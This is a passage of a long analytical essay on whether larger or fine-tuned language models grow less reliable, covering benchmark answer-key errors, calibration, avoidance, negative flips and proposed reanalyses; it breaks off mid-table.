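Suppose 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, and each model answers every question correctly up to some difficulty limit and every harder question incorrectly. Each model is then scored as right 95% of the time up to its limit, and the formula for a flat curve gives a spread of 0.22 times that limit. On a difficulty scale from 0 to 1, a weak model with a limit of 0.2 has a spread of 0.04 and a concordance score of 96, while a strong model with a limit of 0.8 has a spread of 0.17 and a score of 85. The strong model looks less concordant only because it correctly answers more questions on which the key can be wrong.

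*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* shows how common such faults are. The researchers gave several leading models samples of questions from fifteen older benchmarks and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. In a sample of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected one answer. They removed between 41 and 86 of the 250 questions from each of three reading tests. One problem in another mathematics set mentions 14 bags of cookies, but the answer key gives 2 as the number of bags.

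On most of these benchmarks, faulty questions or answer keys caused more than half of the models' apparent failures. The method gives a minimum count of faulty questions, because it misses any question where every model's answer matches a faulty key.

The cleaned versions, which the researchers call platinum benchmarks, still contained questions that a reader would find easy but leading models of January 2025 got wrong. In one, someone who has no spoon stirs coffee with a pen, and "it got full of ink". Most of the models said that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. When a question asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Wrong answer keys cannot explain these errors. They also cannot explain the addition errors in the *Nature* study, because a computer can calculate every sum exactly.

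### Failing once or failing every time

If a model answers easy questions correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of answering a question correctly five times in a row is 0.97⁵, or 86%. If it instead always fails the same 3% of questions, that chance is still 97% for a randomly chosen question. Comparing these predictions with the share of questions it answers correctly all five times helps separate random slips from fixed weaknesses.

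*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* provides such a score for 46 models. It expands each of 541 prompts into a group of ten and counts a success only if a model follows the instructions in all ten. Each group contains the original prompt, three rewordings of it, three versions that add another instruction, and three that change a requirement or the task. The middle column below shows accuracy on the original prompts raised to the tenth power.

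| Model | Accuracy on original prompts | All ten, if errors were independent | All ten, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 66% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 92.1% | 44% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 61.6% | 1% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 58.0% | 0.4% | 22.2% |

All four models did much better than they would have if their errors were independent, so their failures must cluster in certain groups of prompts. The clustering is probably stronger than it appears in the table, because some variants are harder than the original.

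GPT-5 lost 18% of its original score under the stricter rule, and GPT-3.5-turbo lost 55%. Part of this gap comes from GPT-5's higher accuracy rather than greater consistency, since the losses would have been 31% and 99% if errors were independent. Consistency still seems to vary separately from accuracy, because the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 ranked 17th among the open models on the original prompts but 7th on the groups of ten.

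Some of the inconsistency is unrelated to how hard people find a task. In a preliminary test with Qwen3-8B, changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could turn many successes into failures, though nobody would call the second request harder. GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% to 90.4% when it had to handle just three rewordings of a prompt as well as the original.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which comes closer to plain repetition, gave 38 models problems from a graduate economics exam in five rounds. When the models weren't asked for an explanation, they got 55% of the unaltered problems right and changed their final answer an average of 0.7 times over the five rounds. If each answer had independently had a 55% chance of being right, they would have switched between right and wrong about twice on average, not counting changes from one wrong answer to another. Many of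 the errors were therefore stable, as we would expect if some problems are much harder for the models than others.

Some failures depend on how a question is worded, and a user could avoid them by asking again in different words. Others are fixed weaknesses that rewording won't help. The *Nature* study's measure of prompting stability separates the two, but difficulty concordance does not, because the success curves average over all 15 wordings.

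### Do people and models still find the same things hard?

More recent evidence suggests that models' errors often do match human difficulty. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 questions about the best explanation for something. The share of models that solved a question correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who did, after adjusting for prompt length. People were right 85% of the time on questions that at least three-quarters of the models solved, but only 49% on questions that at least three-quarters failed.

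The result for one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, was similar. People averaged 82.5% on the questions it got right and 47.8%, slightly below chance, on those it got wrong. The same questions seem to have misled both people and the model. This supports the *Nature* study's finding that human difficulty predicts model errors. But a correlation of 0.67 is still compatible with failures on easy questions, and it doesn't show whether agreement rises or falls with model size.

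Part of the remaining disagreement may come from rating every question on one difficulty scale. A model might know graduate-level chemistry but be bad at manipulating letters. An easy fact and an easy spelling puzzle would get the same score, so the model's errors would look erratic. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found an early example in programs for continuing letter series. Two programs that relied on arithmetic progressions solved some difficult series but failed simpler ones that followed a different pattern.

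In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) therefore propose several general scales instead of one. With separate scores for knowledge and spelling, the imaginary model might succeed up to a certain level on each scale and fail above it. Its developers could then predict its errors, even if a user relying on intuition still found them baffling.

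METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes human time as a well-chosen proxy that nonetheless reduces all aspects of difficulty to a single number.

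The gap between the two horizons indicates how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, but its size in hours is misleading. Suppose the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*t*₅₀)<sup>*β*</sup>)

where *t*₅₀ is the 50% horizon and *β* sets the steepness of the fall. The 80% horizon is then *t*₅₀ divided by 4<sup>1/*β*</sup>. If *β* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours. The gap has grown from 45 minutes to 12 hours, yet both models succeed four times out of five on tasks a quarter as long as their 50% horizon.

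Ordinary progress would therefore widen the gap in hours. Only a larger ratio between the horizons would mean that success falls off less sharply as tasks get longer, and even that could come from poorer time estimates for long tasks. The spread of a success curve has the same problem because it is measured in the same units as difficulty. If the curve keeps its shape but moves to tasks 16 times as long, its spread becomes 16 times as large in hours but stays the same on a logarithmic scale.

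### Gains on hard questions only

The *Nature* study's best evidence on concordance is its comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5-turbo, in which most of the improvement came on harder questions. Both models answered the same questions, so noise in the difficulty ratings and faulty answer keys affect both, and the comparison does not depend on the formula for spread.

Suppose an older and a newer model both get 80% of the easier half of a test right, while the older model gets 10% of the harder half right and the newer one gets 60%. The newer model can then have lower concordance with human difficulty even though it is no worse on either half.

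| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Easier half | 80% | 80% |
| Harder half | 10% | 60% |
| Concordance score | 79 | 71 |
| Normalised generality | 0.71 | 0.24 |

Concordance falls on both versions of the measure, so the choice of formula doesn't explain the fall. The newer model's errors are harder to predict from difficulty, but it makes no more errors on easy questions than the older model does. The risk is that people who see it solve hard problems will stop checking its answers to easy ones, one in five of which are still wrong.

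That claim is narrower than saying larger models have become worse at easy questions. Distinguishing a persistent failure rate on easy questions from a more gradual decline with difficulty would require fitting the ceiling and slope of each success curve separately.

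## Is model size the cause of the trend?

Avoidance almost disappeared between GPT-3 ada and GPT-4, but the model details listed by Zhou and colleagues show that OpenAI changed much more than size. The four raw GPT-3 models all came out in 2020 and were trained on 300 billion tokens (fragments of text), but the largest has 500 times as many parameters as the smallest. The next four models, from text-davinci-001 to GPT-3.5-turbo, probably all have 175 billion parameters, the same as the largest raw model. They differ in how OpenAI refined them, first by fine-tuning on human-written examples and the best model outputs, then by reinforcement learning from human feedback, and finally with safety training and a moderation filter.

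Differences in avoidance among those four therefore can't come from the number of parameters. The shaping and release date changed again with GPT-4, and OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, data or training compute. Nobody can tell from this series alone how much of the change came from size.

### What the matched pairs isolate

In each of the nine matched pairs from LLaMA 2 and BLOOM, the two models have the same size and initial training. If the test conditions are also the same, any difference between the two comes from shaping.

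The pairs of models don't show which part of the shaping mattered. Meta combined human feedback with several kinds of safety training in its chat models. BigScience trained BLOOMz further on many tasks with instructions, without human feedback or safety training. Zhou and colleagues report similar results for BLOOM, so the fall in avoidance probably doesn't depend on human raters who prefer confident answers, and learning to carry out instructions may be enough to cause it.

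Subtracting the raw model's result from the shaped-up model's at each size would also show whether shaping affects large models more, but BigScience did not shape all its models by the same amount. Zhou and colleagues list 0.5 billion tokens of further training for the 1.1-billion-parameter BLOOMz model, 8.4 billion tokens for the 3-billion-parameter model, and about 2 billion tokens for the 176-billion-parameter model. A difference between a small and a large BLOOMz model could therefore reflect the amount of further training as well as size.

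Shaping cannot explain why wrong answers also became more common among the larger raw models. Size or training data must have caused that increase, although the increase may only mean that larger raw models produce less non-conforming output.

### Thirty-two models from three families

Models in one family share much of their training data, design and developers' methods, so their results tend to be similar. Survey statisticians use a simple formula to estimate how many independent observations such a sample is worth when calculating an average:

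effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of models, *m* the number per family and *r* the correlation between models in the same family. With 32 models, about 10.7 per family and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of models is between five and six. If a trend with size appears in all three families, researchers have seen it three times.

Even the three families are not fully independent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which larger models made more correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. It also cites a finding that models differing only in their random seed, an arbitrary starting number, can have identical accuracy yet disagree on 70% of individual predictions. Developers usually release one model of each size, so some differences between sizes could be due to chance in training. The 4.2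 million answers in the *Nature* study make each model's score precise, but they can't make up for the small number of families.

### Unequal test conditions

Zhou and colleagues limited most models' replies to between 72 and 384 tokens on four of the benchmarks, but let GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 use up to 1,000. A reply cut off before it gives an answer can look like avoidance, so a longer limit can turn apparent avoidance into right or wrong answers. This probably explains little of the fall in avoidance, because the limits left enough room for the answer in about 99% of cases. The extra space could still have helped GPT-4 work through a hard chemistry question step by step.

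The researchers ran the largest BLOOMz model in compressed form, at about four bits per parameter, so that it would fit on their computers. Its raw counterpart ran on Hugging Face's servers. The two models therefore differ in compression as well as shaping. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) summarises evidence that larger models tolerate more compression before their performance collapses, so compression probably had little effect on this model.

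The LLaMA 2 pairs have a similar problem. The researchers ran the chat versions on their own computers and the raw versions on Together.AI, a commercial service, with default settings for when to stop generating text. If those defaults differed, the amount of irrelevant text could have differed too. The text-matching rules that scored the answers could also have made more mistakes with some models than others. These problems seem too small to cause the large gap between raw and shaped-up models, but they make small differences between individual models hard to interpret.

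The figures for training compute contain at least one probable error. A standard estimate is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For LLaMA-13b, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, this estimate gives 7.8 × 10²² operations, but the study lists 4.55 × 10²². The listed figure is only 13% higher than the one for LLaMA-7b, which has about half as many parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens. The BLOOM figures are all about 1.5 to 1.6 times the estimate, perhaps because their source counted operations differently. Neither discrepancy could change the trend much, because the plot's compute scale is logarithmic and very wide. Correcting LLaMA-13b would move one point slightly, and correcting BLOOM would shift all the BLOOM points sideways by about the same amount.

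A more serious limitation is that compute depends on both model size and the amount of training data, so a trend with compute is not necessarily a trend with size. For example, BLOOM-176b and LLaMA-65b used nearly the same compute, but BLOOM has 2.7 times as many parameters and LLaMA was trained on almost four times as many tokens.

### Shaping makes calibration worse

Researchers had linked overconfidence to shaping before the *Nature* study. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger raw models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that training on human feedback made calibration worse. In 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 also showed that the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy before shaping but not afterward.

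Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested a small and a large model from each of three families to separate the effects of size and shaping in newer models. They also separated the effect of shaping from that of the chat format, the labels that mark whether text comes from the user or the model. They measured confidence by the probability each model assigned to each option. The table shows calibration error on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

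| | Raw | Shaped-up, without chat format | Shaped-up, with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Shaping raised calibration error by an average of 13.1 percentage points, and the chat format added another 2.7. Shaping accounted for most of the increase in every family. Size made little difference among the raw models, where the larger one was slightly better calibrated in two families and worse in the third.

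Shaping and the chat format together damaged calibration less in the larger model of each family, by an average of about 10 points compared with about 22 in the smaller models. Greater accuracy may explain part of this difference, since a model that is usually right has less room to be overconfident. But the results contradict the idea that calibration gets worse because models get bigger.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message, which they call an ownership bias. They showed models a question with one of its four options already filled in as the answer and asked how confident the model was in it. The difference averaged 16 to 27 points, depending on how they asked, and was 8 to 22 points for GPT-5.2.

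This effect does not consistently grow or shrink with model size. When models described their confidence in words, the effect was 24 points for the small Llama and 3 for the large one, but 42 for the small Qwen and 46 for the large one. The effect also shows how much measured overconfidence can depend on the format of the question. When the answers appeared as a model's own, its confidence in the four options totaled about 200% to 315%, although only one could be right.

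Shaping seems to have a similar effect on how often models decline to answer. According to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), training a model to abstain fixes the share of questions it answers, and this share tends to fall within a narrow range even when the training rewards differ. The paper proposes training a model only for accuracy, then using a separate confidence estimate to decide which answers to withhold.

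### Size or developer?

Comparing models from different developers can make a difference in shaping look like an effect of size. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tested three OpenAI models and three smaller open models on SimpleQA and concluded that the larger models were better calibrated. The wrong-answer shares below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Correct | Declined | Wrong-answer share |
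|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 8% | 88% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 6% | 92% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 7% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 6% | 19% | 80% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 5% | 21% | 78% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 5% | 33% | 65% |

The OpenAI models declined 7% of questions on average and the small open models 24%, but differences between developers explain this gap better than differences in size. GPT-4o-mini answered nearly as few questions correctly as the small open models and still hardly ever declined. Among the OpenAI models, the most accurate one declined slightly more often and had the lowest wrong-answer share.

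*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* compared models from the same developer. The researchers asked the models to estimate population statistics, such as the percentage of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and to give a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. All the models were badly overconfident, but Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the questions, and Opus gave none to about 2%. Skipping the hardest questions would have raised Haiku's score, so it can't explain Opus's lead.

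Skipping questions does seem to explain another result. At low reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Pro gave much better estimates than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, but it left 21.5% of the questions without a usable answer. At high effort, it answered all of them and did about as well as Flash. Developers don't publish the sizes of these models, so the researchers inferred size from each model's place in the product range.

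The largest Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models did poorly on *PhantomBench*, which is the strongest recent evidence against larger models. Size could be the cause. But the smaller Qwen 3 models improved with size, so it is at least as plausible that the largest one did poorly because its developer trained it differently.

### Sudden changes and all-or-nothing scores

How researchers score answers can also create a trend with model size. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues catalogued 137 "emergent abilities", which seemed to be absent in smaller models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness comes from the scoring.

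Addition is the clearest example. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. When *p* is 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, that probability is about 0.1%, 11%, 35% and 90%. The model improves steadily at digits, but a score that counts only perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Quanta Magazine reported that the jump disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues counted correct digits instead.

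*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which an underlying score rises smoothly but researchers record only whether it has passed a threshold. Avoidance could change in the same way. If a model answers only when its confidence is above 75%, and its confidence on a set of similar questions rises from 74% to 76%, it will go from declining all of them to answering all of them. A sharp fall in avoidance from one model to the next could therefore result from a very small change in confidence.

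Several later studies found jumps that smoother scores did not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at different stages of training on two multiple-choice exams. Performance began to improve sharply once their prediction error fell below a certain level, whether performance was measured by accuracy, the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), performance on some tests swung back and forth during training even on a continuous score, although it was stable on ten common datasets.

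*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this work, concludes that the choice of score explains some sudden jumps in ability but not all of them. That seems right. A sudden change in reliability might therefore be real, but researchers need to check it with a continuous score before they look for a cause.

Averages can also hide changes. Berti and colleagues describe cases in which performance on some questions falls and then rises with size, while performance on others does the opposite, so the average hardly moves. Similarly, the overall rate of wrong answers from the shaped-up models in the *Nature* study did not fall with compute, but it might have fallen on some kinds of question and risen on others.

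### Trends that reverse

Larger models do worse on some tasks, at least over some range of sizes. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public competition, identified eleven such tasks by testing models with up to 280 billion parameters. In one of them, Memo Trap, a model has to end a famous phrase with an unexpected word, and larger models are more likely to give the memorized ending instead.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested the same eleven tasks on Google's larger PaLM models. As the models grew, performance fell and then rose again on six of the tasks, and improved throughout on one. The paper attributes the reversal to distractor tasks, such as reciting the phrase in Memo Trap. A medium-sized model is good enough to do the distractor task, but only a larger one can do the intended task instead.

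*Inverse Scaling* (2023), the organisers' paper, reports that on three of the six tasks, including Memo Trap, the larger PaLM models had started to improve but still did worse than the small ones. On another task, which tested whether models obey instructions hidden in the text they are processing, performance rose with size and then fell. A trend in either direction may therefore stop outside the range of models tested, and most of the models in the *Nature* study were smaller than the largest PaLM.

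Selecting tasks can exaggerate such trends. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on a set of "inverse problems", small models were right 66.1% of the time and large ones 41.5%. If the researchers chose these problems because the small models had done better on them, some of that gap is due to chance. If ten small and ten large models each had a 50% chance of solving any problem, the small models would still lead by an average of about 21 points on the problems where they happened to do better. As the title indicates, limiting the length of answers reversed the ranking, so the gap also depended on test conditions. But larger models also did worse than smaller ones within the same model family, which is harder to dismiss if it holds on problems not used in the selection.

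### Fewer errors, but less consistent ones

*The Hot Mess of AI*, from Anthropic's research fellowship programme, shows how a measure of unreliability can rise while errors fall. Hägele and colleagues asked models the same questions at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, as when a model always picks the same wrong option. Variance is the part that changes. The measure they call error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it can rise even when both parts fall, as in this imaginary example:

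| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Error-incoherence | 25% | 50% |

The larger model is better in every way that matters to most users, but its incoherence has doubled. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have a lower error rate and higher incoherence. The wrong-answer share has the same weakness, since it can also rise when a model improves.

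Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more accurate on MMLU and on graduate-level science questions at every level of difficulty, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. As model size increased, errors became less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe the increase as noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 did not on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

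The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". The blogger RobertM objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) that incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments. RobertM also argued that the technical definition of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning, since a model with tiny errors could be extremely "incoherent" and still pursue a harmful goal very effectively.

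In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated the implications. They revised their blog post but defended the paper's results, saying that two of the three settings in its main figure showed a clear increase with intelligence and only the third was mixed.

RobertM has the better argument about size, because only the mixed setting measures language models' answers. In one of the other two, the researchers trained very small models (at most 5 million parameters) to imitate a mathematical procedure, and in the other they asked a handful of people to rank AI models, animals, famous people and organisations. The experiments do support the researchers' more modest conclusion that greater size doesn't reliably make errors more consistent.

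The main finding of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper, that errors become more incoherent as models reason for longer, appeared in every setting. Harder questions might explain this because they need more reasoning, so the paper also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although accuracy was similar. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* suggests instead that the pattern arises because a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. In that case, the pattern would come from the questions and not from a weakness in the models. Comparing attempts at the same question cannot rule this out.

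## Which analyses would tell decline from artifact?

Existing data could settle much of the dispute over the *Nature* study. The study's code repository, described in Ecosyste.ms' *llm-reliability*, contains the models' graded answers, the text-matching rules used to score them, and the plotting code. A reanalysis could take eight steps, most of which would also work on current models.

Suppose a small model gets 300 of 1,000 questions right, avoids 400 and gets 300 wrong, while a large model gets 600 right, avoids 50 and gets 350 wrong. Among the questions not answered correctly, the share with wrong answers rises from 43% to 88%. This rise alone doesn't establish a serious decline, because the same totals can arise in very different ways.

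### 1. Simulate models that only learn more

A simulation can show which trends appear when a model gains knowledge without changing how it handles questions. Random answers would be the wrong starting point, because they describe a model that knows nothing. A better simulation takes the small model's results, turns 300 of its 700 failures into correct answers and leaves the rest alone. The outcome depends on which failures it corrects:

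| Failures corrected | Correct | Avoided | Wrong | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrong answers | 600 | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| Both kinds, in proportion | 600 | 229 | 171 | 43% |
| Only avoided questions | 600 | 100 | 300 | 75% |
| The actual large model | 600 | 50 | 350 | 88% |

This kind of learning can raise the wrong-answer share to 75%, but it cannot raise the number of wrong answers above 300. The large model must therefore have given wrong answers to at least 50 questions that the small one avoided or got right.

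The model could make even those 50 errors without having become less careful. Suppose it answers whenever it has at least a 50% chance of being right. If learning raises its chance on some question from 20% to 60%, it will start answering that question and still be wrong 40% of the time. A second simulation should therefore assign each question a chance of being answered correctly, raise those chances and keep the threshold fixed. If the model judges its chances accurately, no more than about half of its answers to newly attempted questions should be wrong.

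Researchers would then put the simulated answers through the study's formulas, including the one for difficulty concordance. An observed trend would count as evidence of decline if it fell outside the range of, say, 95% of the simulations. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* used a similar cutoff. It shuffled each model's yes-or-no confidence judgements 100 times, keeping the number of yeses the same, and looked for patterns stronger than those in 95% of the shuffled sets. Shuffling works for testing whether confidence contains any shared information, but it would not suit a test for decline because it destroys the knowledge that the simulated model should keep.

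Simulating a model that really does get worse would also test whether the method can detect decline. The main weakness is that the result depends on guesses about which questions a model learns first.

### 2. Follow each question from the small model to the large one

A transition table replaces those guesses with the models' actual answers. It shows what happened to each question between the small model and the large one. Here is one table that fits the totals:

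| Small model | Large model correct | Large model avoided | Large model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 280 | 0 | 20 | 300 |
| Avoided | 100 | 50 | 250 | 400 |
| Wrong | 220 | 0 | 80 | 300 |
| Total | 600 | 50 | 350 | 1,000 |

And here is another:

| Small model | Large model correct | Large model avoided | Large model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 280 | 0 | 20 | 300 |
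| Avoided | 300 | 50 | 50 | 400 |
| Wrong | 20 | 0 | 280 | 300 |
| Total | 600 | 50 | 350 | 1,000 |

In both tables, the large model attempts 350 questions that the small one avoided. It gets 250 of them wrong (71%) in the first table and 50 (14%) in the second. A fixed threshold of 50% could easily produce the second result but not the first. In the second table, the large model correctly answers 300 of the 400 questions that the small one avoided, and 280 of its 350 errors are on questions that the small model also got wrong.

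The first table would show a real drop in reliability only if the small model had deliberately refused to answer those questions. If it had produced rambling text, the large model may simply have started answering. Researchers also need to estimate the small model's threshold for answering, which they could do from the error rate among its least confident answers. A model that already answered questions on which it had a 20% chance of being right could produce the first table without any change in that threshold.

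Each table also has 20 negative flips, which are questions that the small model got right and the large one got wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied negative flips in open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 answered "blue whale", which the test counts as correct, and Qwen3 answered "howler monkey". On HumanEval, a programming test, the older versions solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each newer version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. The old and new models were about the same size, so flips evidently accompany updates in general.

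Some flips are pure chance. If two models each have an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, the first will be right and the second wrong 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). On 1,000 such questions, there would be about 160 negative flips and as many in the other direction, even though the models are equally accurate. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't remove it, because rounding and server load can still change a model's output, as Rabanser and colleagues point out. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found flips in older language systems after even the slightest changes in training.

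The remedy is to run each model several times and subtract the flips that occur between two runs of the same model. The *Nature* data have one answer per wording, so flips between wordings would have to be the baseline. That baseline is too high, because changing the wording adds variation. For new experiments, Sheng and Lu mention a more precise method, the Reliable Change Index, which uses repeated answers to judge whether performance on an individual question has changed.

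Studies also define the flip rate differently. Sheng and Lu divide by the questions the old model got right, which gives 20/300, or 6.7%. Dividing by all questions gives 2%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) notes that this rate cannot exceed the new model's error rate, which makes models of different accuracy hard to compare. It therefore divides by the new model's errors, which gives 20/350, or 5.7%. The same limit may partly explain why *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when an update brought a smaller gain in accuracy, since a smaller gain leaves more errors.

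### 3. Compare error rates at equal coverage

Coverage is the fraction of questions a model answers, and risk is the fraction of those answers that are wrong. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of trading coverage against risk to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a classifier should refuse to decide.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* uses an example to show why models need to be compared at equal coverage. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those answers right. Another answers 80% and gets 90% right. Of all questions, the first gets 0.05% wrong and about 5% right, while the second gets 8% wrong and 72% right. These figures don't show which model is better at declining, because the second might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

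To tell decline from artifact, researchers have each model answer every question, sort its answers by confidence, and calculate the error rate among the most confident 10%, 20% and so on. These error rates form a curve, and changing the confidence threshold for answering only moves a model along it. If a larger model makes more errors than a smaller one at the same coverage (the share of questions answered), raising its threshold won't fix the problem.

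*Safety-Flag* (2026) tests language models as content moderators and compares two sizes of Qwen2.5. In the half of answers each model was most confident about, the 7-billion-parameter version was wrong 8.4% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter version 4.4%. In a random half, the rates were 20.5% and 13.6%. Selecting answers by confidence therefore cut the error rate by 59% for the smaller model and 68% for the larger one. The larger model also did better under two other ways of ranking answers from different datasets, although its error rate reached 11.2% under one of them. These results are some evidence against decline, but they cover only one pair of models and one kind of task.

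The curve depends on the confidence signal. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), Qwen-7B at 80% coverage was wrong on 36.9% of the school science questions it answered when its answers were ranked by average word probability, and on 27.1% when they were ranked by the model's own check of each answer. On TruthfulQA, the total probability of the answer worked better than either. A convincing decline should therefore appear with several signals. The *Nature* data contain no confidence scores, but the agreement among a model's answers to the 15 wordings could stand in for them.

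A more knowledgeable model will also tend to have a lower curve even if its confidence is useless. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention* separates the two effects for systems that start from the same model:

risk = *r*₀/*c* − *G*<sub>ans</sub> − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × *G*<sub>dis</sub>

Here *r*₀ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything, and *c* is the coverage after the change. *G*<sub>ans</sub> is the number of errors corrected minus the number introduced, as a share of the answers given. *G*<sub>dis</sub> is the share of declined questions that the starting model got wrong.

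Suppose the starting model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After further training, it declines to answer 20 questions, 15 of which it used to get wrong. Among the other 80, it corrects ten errors and introduces four. That leaves 40 − 15 − 10 + 4 = 19 errors in 80 answers, or 24%.

The researchers used this formula to compare models trained to abstain with their starting models plus an outside confidence estimate. With the best estimate, the starting models chose which questions to decline just as well. They would have got about 85% of their declined questions wrong, compared with 84% for the trained models. The trained models did better because they gave better answers. The same formula would suit the nine pairs of raw and shaped-up models in the *Nature* study. If shaping damaged discrimination, *G*<sub>dis</sub> would be lower after shaping at the same coverage.

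Psychologists' measures of metacognition would not avoid the problem of differing ability. Metacognitive sensitivity rises with performance. Metacognitive efficiency is meant to correct for this, but Servajean and Servajean note that recent studies cast doubt on whether it is independent of performance. A difference between two models is more convincing if it also appears where they are about equally accurate.

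OpenAI's proposal to penalise errors offers another way to compare models with different coverage. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) writes a score of this kind as

score = ((1 − *t*)*C* − *tE*) / *N* = coverage × (1 − risk − *t*)

where *C* is the number of right answers, *E* the number of wrong ones, *N* the number of questions and *t* the confidence target. A model that declines everything scores zero. The small and large models from the transition tables would score as follows:

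| Confidence target | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.125 |
| 75% | −0.150 | −0.113 |
| 90% | −0.240 | −0.255 |

The large model gets 300 more questions right and 50 more wrong, so it scores higher unless the penalty for an error is more than six times the credit for a right answer. At targets of 75% and 90%, both models would have scored higher by declining every question, but neither was told the penalty, as it would be in a fair test. If the larger model scored lower on a fair test, that would be a real disadvantage for users to whom errors do as much harm as the penalty assumes. We couldn't identify the cause from the score, because both transition tables give the same one.

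### 4. Fit success curves with a floor and an upper limit

A single concordance score mixes several properties of a model that a fitted curve can separate:

chance of success = *g* + (*u* − *g*) / (1 + e<sup>*s*(*h* − *m*)</sup>)

The difficulty of the question is *h*. The guessing floor *g* is the success rate on impossible questions, and the upper limit *u* is the success rate on very easy ones. The midpoint *m* is the difficulty at which success is halfway between *g* and *u*, and *s* sets how steeply success falls as difficulty rises. The table compares an imaginary small model with three possible larger ones. Difficulty runs from 0 to 100, and the guessing floor is zero.

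| | Upper limit | Midpoint | Slope | Success at 10 | At 50 | At 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 95% | 30 | 0.10 | 84% | 11% | 0% |
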